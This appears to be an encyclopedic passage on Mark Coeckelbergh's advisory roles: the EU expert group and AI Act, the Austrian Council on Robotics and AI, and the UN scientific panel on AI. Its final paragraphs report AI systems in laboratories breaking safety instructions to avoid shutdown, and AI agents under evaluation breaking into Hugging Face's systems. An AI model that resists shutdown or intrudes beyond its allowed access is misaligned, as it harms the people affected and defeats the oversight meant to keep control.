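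EU law now partly answers Coeckelbergh's question about traceability. The Commission suggested that developers of high-risk AI keep records of how they selected, trained on and tested data, and of how they programmed the system. The AI Act requires similar technical documentation, and high-risk systems must also automatically log events while they run, which is similar to the ethical black box. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. What counts as a good enough explanation of a neural network's output is still a research question, as Coeckelbergh had said.

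He had also asked which legal instruments should settle responsibility for harm. He suggested looking at negligence, which depends on whether someone had a duty of care, and at product liability, under which the producer pays regardless of fault. In 2024 the EU revised its product liability directive to treat software as a product. But the Commission withdrew its separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents.

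The complaint about ethics is stronger if it is about a lack of people independent enough to question a technology. Coeckelbergh and Metzinger wrote that the group had proposed a professorial chair in AI ethics for every major European university, 720 by their figure, and that the Commission had ignored the proposal. The Commission White Paper does not mention such chairs. Its section on skills covers master's programmes in AI, the recruitment of top professors and scientists, and the possible use of the assessment list as a curriculum for developers, but not the training of ethicists.

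Both men had a stake in this proposal. Coeckelbergh was a professor in the field, and on the expert group Metzinger represented the European University Association, which had some 850 member universities. The need they described was real, since a company that must assess its own systems needs staff who can recognise an ethical problem. It is less clear that meeting it required 720 new chairs, and they gave no costs.

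### The experts' part in the process

The article ends by describing how the Commission developed its White Paper without direct input from the expert group, published it without waiting for the group's final results, and left members to read about it in the press. Coeckelbergh and Metzinger concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

According to the Commission's own text, the group was still revising its work in light of the trial and would finish by June 2020, which confirms the complaint about timing. The claim that nobody sent members a copy rests on the two philosophers' word, though they were in a position to know. The omission was discourteous but broke no rule.

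The Commission was in a hurry because Ursula von der Leyen had promised, before taking office as its president, to put forward legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. Her term began on 1 December 2019, which gave officials until early March. The Commission's White Paper appeared after eleven weeks, but it contained options for a law rather than a proposed law. She therefore missed her target in substance, and the group still lost its chance to finish its work before the White Paper because of the deadline.

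In the Commission's defence, it was only starting a consultation, and anyone, including the group's members, could comment until 19 May 2020. The revised assessment list came out in July, too late for that deadline but nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission also had a reason not to wait indefinitely, because Denmark and Malta were already introducing their own labels and certificates, and it feared that different national rules would divide the single market.

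Being left out of the last stage of drafting also does not mean having no influence. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission dates the start of the preparatory work to the creation of the expert group in 2018. A draft committee report from the European Parliament (2022) cites the Ethics Guidelines, the Policy Recommendations and the group's definition of AI. A recital in the AI Act recalls the Ethics Guidelines and their seven requirements, and encourages their use in designing AI models and drawing up codes of conduct. Recitals create no duties of their own, but the requirements clearly overlap with the Act's binding articles on oversight, robustness and data. Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the group's documents as preparatory works for the Act, and criticises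 both for putting human beings too firmly at the centre.

This evidence concerns the group as a whole, and the recital names no individual member. It is much harder to show that the 2020 article changed anything. The Commission abandoned the double condition for high-risk AI between February 2020 and April 2021, after Coeckelbergh and Metzinger had attacked it, but the German proposal for five levels predated their article. Many others also pressed for bans. The expert group had called for a ban on mass scoring in 2019, and in June 2020 the digital rights network EDRi, after consulting 28 organisations, published *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Chander, 2020), which addressed uses the law should not permit. Officials could have read the philosophers' article while the consultation was open, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it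 influenced them.

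## The Austrian Council on Robotics and AI and later advisory posts

When the European Commission appointed Coeckelbergh in June 2018, he was already advising the Austrian government. The Ministry for Transport, Innovation and Technology had presented the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in August 2017 at the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Tyrol. The council's members formally constituted it on 24 October.

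The ministry introduced most of them in a fact sheet, *Akzeptanz von Robotern* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, Innovation und Technologie), together with a survey on attitudes to robots. For the survey, the research institute SORA interviewed 1,000 people aged 16 or over, half by telephone and half online. Of these, 67% agreed strongly or fairly that Austria needed a comprehensive strategy for dealing with robots. This figure is not very informative, since few people object to a strategy whose content they do not know. Two thirds also wanted the law to specify the jobs in which robots may replace people. Among employed respondents, 54% felt worried or angry about robots at work, but only 30% of all respondents felt that way about robots in the home.

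By November 2018 the Austrian Council had nine members. Sabine Köszegi chaired it, and her deputy was Matthias Scheutz, a cognitive and computer scientist at Tufts University. Sylvia Kuba came from the Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. Franz Höller, chief technology officer of the Linz company KEBA, apparently took the seat the ministry had reserved for the Federation of Austrian Industries. The others were academics in engineering, law, psychology and, in Coeckelbergh's case, philosophy. Companies therefore had a much smaller share of the seats than on the AI HLEG.

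The ministry asked the Austrian Council to identify the opportunities and risks of robots, autonomous systems and AI, and to draw up a strategic framework for the ministry's activities. The council was to advise on economic conditions that help Austrian industry compete, legal rules that keep people safe and comply with EU law, ways of preventing harm early, and information for the public. The members interpreted this request broadly and addressed their recommendations to the whole federal government.

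### The Austrian Council report of 2018

The Austrian Council published its first written statement, *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten*, in November 2018 (Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz, 2018; hereafter "the Austrian Council report"). The council's nine members did not indicate who wrote which part, so the report is evidence of what they were willing to publish together, but only indirect evidence of what Coeckelbergh thought.

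They started from principles that were already widely accepted: human rights, fairness and solidarity, democracy, non-discrimination and responsibility. To these they added responsible innovation and "Ethically Aligned Design", an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE that resembles ethics by design. For a national strategy, the members then recommended five principles:

- respect for ethical principles and European values
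- safe technology
- human responsibility
- attention to social and ecological consequences
- broad involvement of citizens

In the most philosophical passage, on human responsibility, the members discussed a self-driving car that might have to ignore a stop sign to avoid a rear-end collision, or choose between the lives of its passengers and those of other road users. They concluded that machines neither can nor should bear moral responsibility, and that the law must divide it clearly among developers, manufacturers, operators and users. But they did not want this to excuse building machines without ethical safeguards, and recommended building algorithms for ethical behaviour into the design. The two demands are compatible, because a safeguard can make a harmful action less likely and a person still has to answer for it if it happens.

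The Austrian Council summed up its approach in three cornerstones. "Smart Governance" meant involving citizens and all other interested groups in the strategy. "Smart Innovation" meant targeted public investment that took account of Austria's many small and medium-sized firms. "Smart Regulation" meant new European standards where existing ones were inadequate, without unnecessarily holding back innovation. The Council's more detailed advice covered four fields of action.

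| Field of action | Problem as the members saw it in 2018 | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, research and the economy | Strong specialists but no overall strategy | Invest in suitable niches; choose pilot applications quickly; test sensitive ones in protected settings |
| Work and skills | Forecasts that put 9–14% of jobs at risk; a possible rise in insecure work | Train and retrain workers; encourage women into technical jobs; counter insecure employment |
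| Society and law | Discrimination, emotional attachment to machines, unclear liability | Review ethical and legal rules; develop tools for certification and auditing |
| Awareness and communication | Fears fed by science fiction and a lack of factual information | Involve citizens in the strategy; arrange school visits to laboratories |

The Austrian Council included small loans among its examples of risky predictions about individuals, so its analysis applies to a bank that screens applications with a trained model. The members were concerned that training data can reproduce existing prejudices and that often nobody can reconstruct how much weight each factor had in the result. They noted that EU data protection law already restricted fully automated decisions but did not oblige a company to disclose its algorithm. They proposed checking such systems against legal and ethical standards,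 but did not say whether an outside body should do this, a question that later mattered a great deal in the AI Act.

Some of the advice is in tension with positions Coeckelbergh took elsewhere. For pilot projects, the Austrian Council distinguished only between unproblematic and sensitive areas of application. In 2020 he and Metzinger criticized the Commission for a similarly crude division. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Austrian Council was choosing where to run pilot projects, while the Commission was deciding which systems would be subject to new legal duties.

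The recommendations on citizens are more open to criticism. In its section on ethics, the Austrian Council wanted participation so that the whole of society would benefit from new technology, but in its advice on communication it said the purpose was to inform people and increase their acceptance. Responsible innovation requires more than acceptance, and a government could have followed the advice on communication with a good public relations campaign.

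In 2018, the members considered learning systems limited to very specific tasks and thought that no known method could produce human-like general intelligence. They also warned against careless forecasts, because a review of predictions made between 1950 and 2012 had found experts no more accurate than laypeople. By July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Coeckelbergh had joined, was describing general-purpose systems that converse fluently, write working code and reason at expert level in mathematics and science (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

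The Austrian Council acknowledged that developments could overtake its report, which it called provisional. It considered it impossible to plan for the long term with complete information. It recommended that the government develop its strategy in small steps rather than as one grand plan, monitor research continuously and revise its measures regularly.

### The connection with Brussels

Coeckelbergh and Köszegi sat on both the Austrian Council and the AI HLEG. The Austrian Council saw exchanging information with the European experts as part of its job and urged the government to work closely with them and with the European AI Alliance. It also thought Austria could adopt the aims of the Commission's April 2018 strategy without reservation.

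Köszegi and Coeckelbergh belonged to both groups and could have brought ideas from either one to the other. The Austrian Council report appeared a month before the first draft of the Ethics Guidelines and had a separate principle on social and ecological consequences. The AI HLEG's draft had no such requirement, but its final text did. Köszegi or Coeckelbergh may have argued for the change, though the AI HLEG also had public comments to consider.

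Coeckelbergh's influence on the Austrian text is equally hard to trace. Responsible innovation is one of his long-standing interests, according to the biography on his website, and the "ethical black box" appears in both the Austrian Council report and his 2019 article. He may have suggested these ideas, but other explanations are just as good. The Council cited other scholars for responsible innovation, and UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, for the black box. The device it described would store an AI system's algorithms and decision rules, and differs somewhat from the robot recorder in Coeckelbergh's article. The report's reference list includes publications by Scheutz and by Martina Mara, the Council member who specialised in robot psychology, but none by Coeckelbergh.

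### The national strategy and the end of the Austrian Council

The Austrian cabinet commissioned a national AI strategy in November 2018, the month the Austrian Council report came out, but did not adopt the strategy until September 2021. The Austrian court of audit's report on AI in the federal administration, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (Rechnungshof Österreich, 2025), attributes part of the delay to changes of government in June 2019 and January 2020.

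The finished strategy had 13 fields of action and 64 measures. Several fields correspond to the Austrian Council's priorities, including ethical principles, the legal framework, work, training and dialogue with society. The ministry responsible for technology also called the strategy an "agile" document that it could adapt, which resembles the Austrian Council's advice to proceed in small steps. These similarities do not prove that officials copied from the Austrian Council's report, because both texts followed the Commission's 2018 strategy and most governments were considering the same subjects.

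The government did not follow all of the advice. The Austrian Council had called for significant public investment, but the strategy contained no budget, although the Commission had asked member states to state their planned spending. The strategy also did not assign measures to particular ministries. The Rechnungshof Österreich found most of the measures general and abstract, and considered the strategy out of date after three years because of the spread of generative AI. The Austrian Council had recommended regular revision to prevent this. In November 2024 the government published an implementation plan with 47 more concrete measures, but the auditors found that it still lacked costs, timetables and measurable targets. FORWIT, Austria's research council, says that it and a newer advisory body, the AI Advisory Board, had asked the next government for a complete overhaul of the strategy.

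It is unclear when and how the Austrian Council ended. The auditors examined the ministries between March and June 2024 and did not include the Council among the main national bodies concerned with AI, so it had probably stopped working by then. Coeckelbergh's University of Vienna profile still lists him as a member, but the profile is also out of date about the AI HLEG.

Parliament created the AI Advisory Board by law in 2024. It advises the federal government and the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, follows technical developments and contributes to the national strategy. *Artificial Intelligence. From a Human Perspective* (Digital Austria), a page on the government's digital policy site, lists the board's eleven members, who include Köszegi but not Coeckelbergh. The chancellor and the finance minister nominated the members, and there is no public explanation of why they chose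 her and not him. Köszegi's career is therefore a better guide than his to Austrian thinking on AI from the 2018 report to the present.

Coeckelbergh has had other posts in Austria. His university profile lists the Advisory Council on Automated Mobility, and his own biography lists the expert council of the Austrian UNESCO Commission, but neither gives dates or duties. There is no evidence that he helped draft UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. He has also been a member of the Federal Advisory Committee on Data and Artificial Intelligence in his native Belgium.

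### The UN's scientific panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Coeckelbergh to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years. He is one of 40 members appointed from more than 2,600 candidates, and the UN lists him under Belgium. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they serve in a personal capacity.

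The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Euronews, 2026). By the panel's own figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, so the country with the most to regulate voted against the panel. Its opposition matters because such bodies need both political acceptance and scientific independence to keep their authority, as Tony Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

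The UN panel also has a different task from Coeckelbergh's earlier groups, the AI HLEG and the Austrian Council, which recommended policies to governments. It assesses evidence relevant to policy but does not recommend policies.

Coeckelbergh discussed the appointment in *Belgian philosopher* (UNRIC), an interview with the UN's regional information centre. He said the panel's recommendations were unlikely to become binding any time soon, but that advisory work was still "very meaningful" because the world had to prepare for binding rules. He also intended to bring the ethical concerns into the panel's scientific work. His answer is a reasonable defence of giving advice early, but it sets a low standard, since almost any advice can count as preparation.

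Asked about the biggest risk, he named political and psychological harms. He worries about voter manipulation, surveillance, the power of large technology companies over individual citizens, and an information environment in which nobody can be sure what is true. He also mentioned addiction and dependence as chatbots seem more convincingly like persons, especially among children, lonely people and those with mental health problems. The Austrian Council had warned of one-sided emotional attachments to social robots eight years earlier. He was less concerned about AI "becoming conscious or taking over", which is consistent with his view of superintelligence in *AI Ethics*.

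The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since published evidence on both kinds of danger. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel linked chatbots that reinforce users' false beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and described a gradual loss of the shared reality that democracy depends on. These findings support Coeckelbergh's priorities. But the panel also found that reliable methods of keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members broadly agreed with the findings, though none had to endorse every point.

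In September the panel published its first thematic brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not regard stopping this incident as proof that people will keep control of more capable agents.

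Coeckelbergh spoke of the panel's work as still to come, so the interview probably predates both publications. They make it harder to treat loss of control as a remote concern, as he did in 2020, but they do not refute his ranking, because the psychological and political harms are already affecting many people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027. Coeckelbergh's term runs until February 2029.
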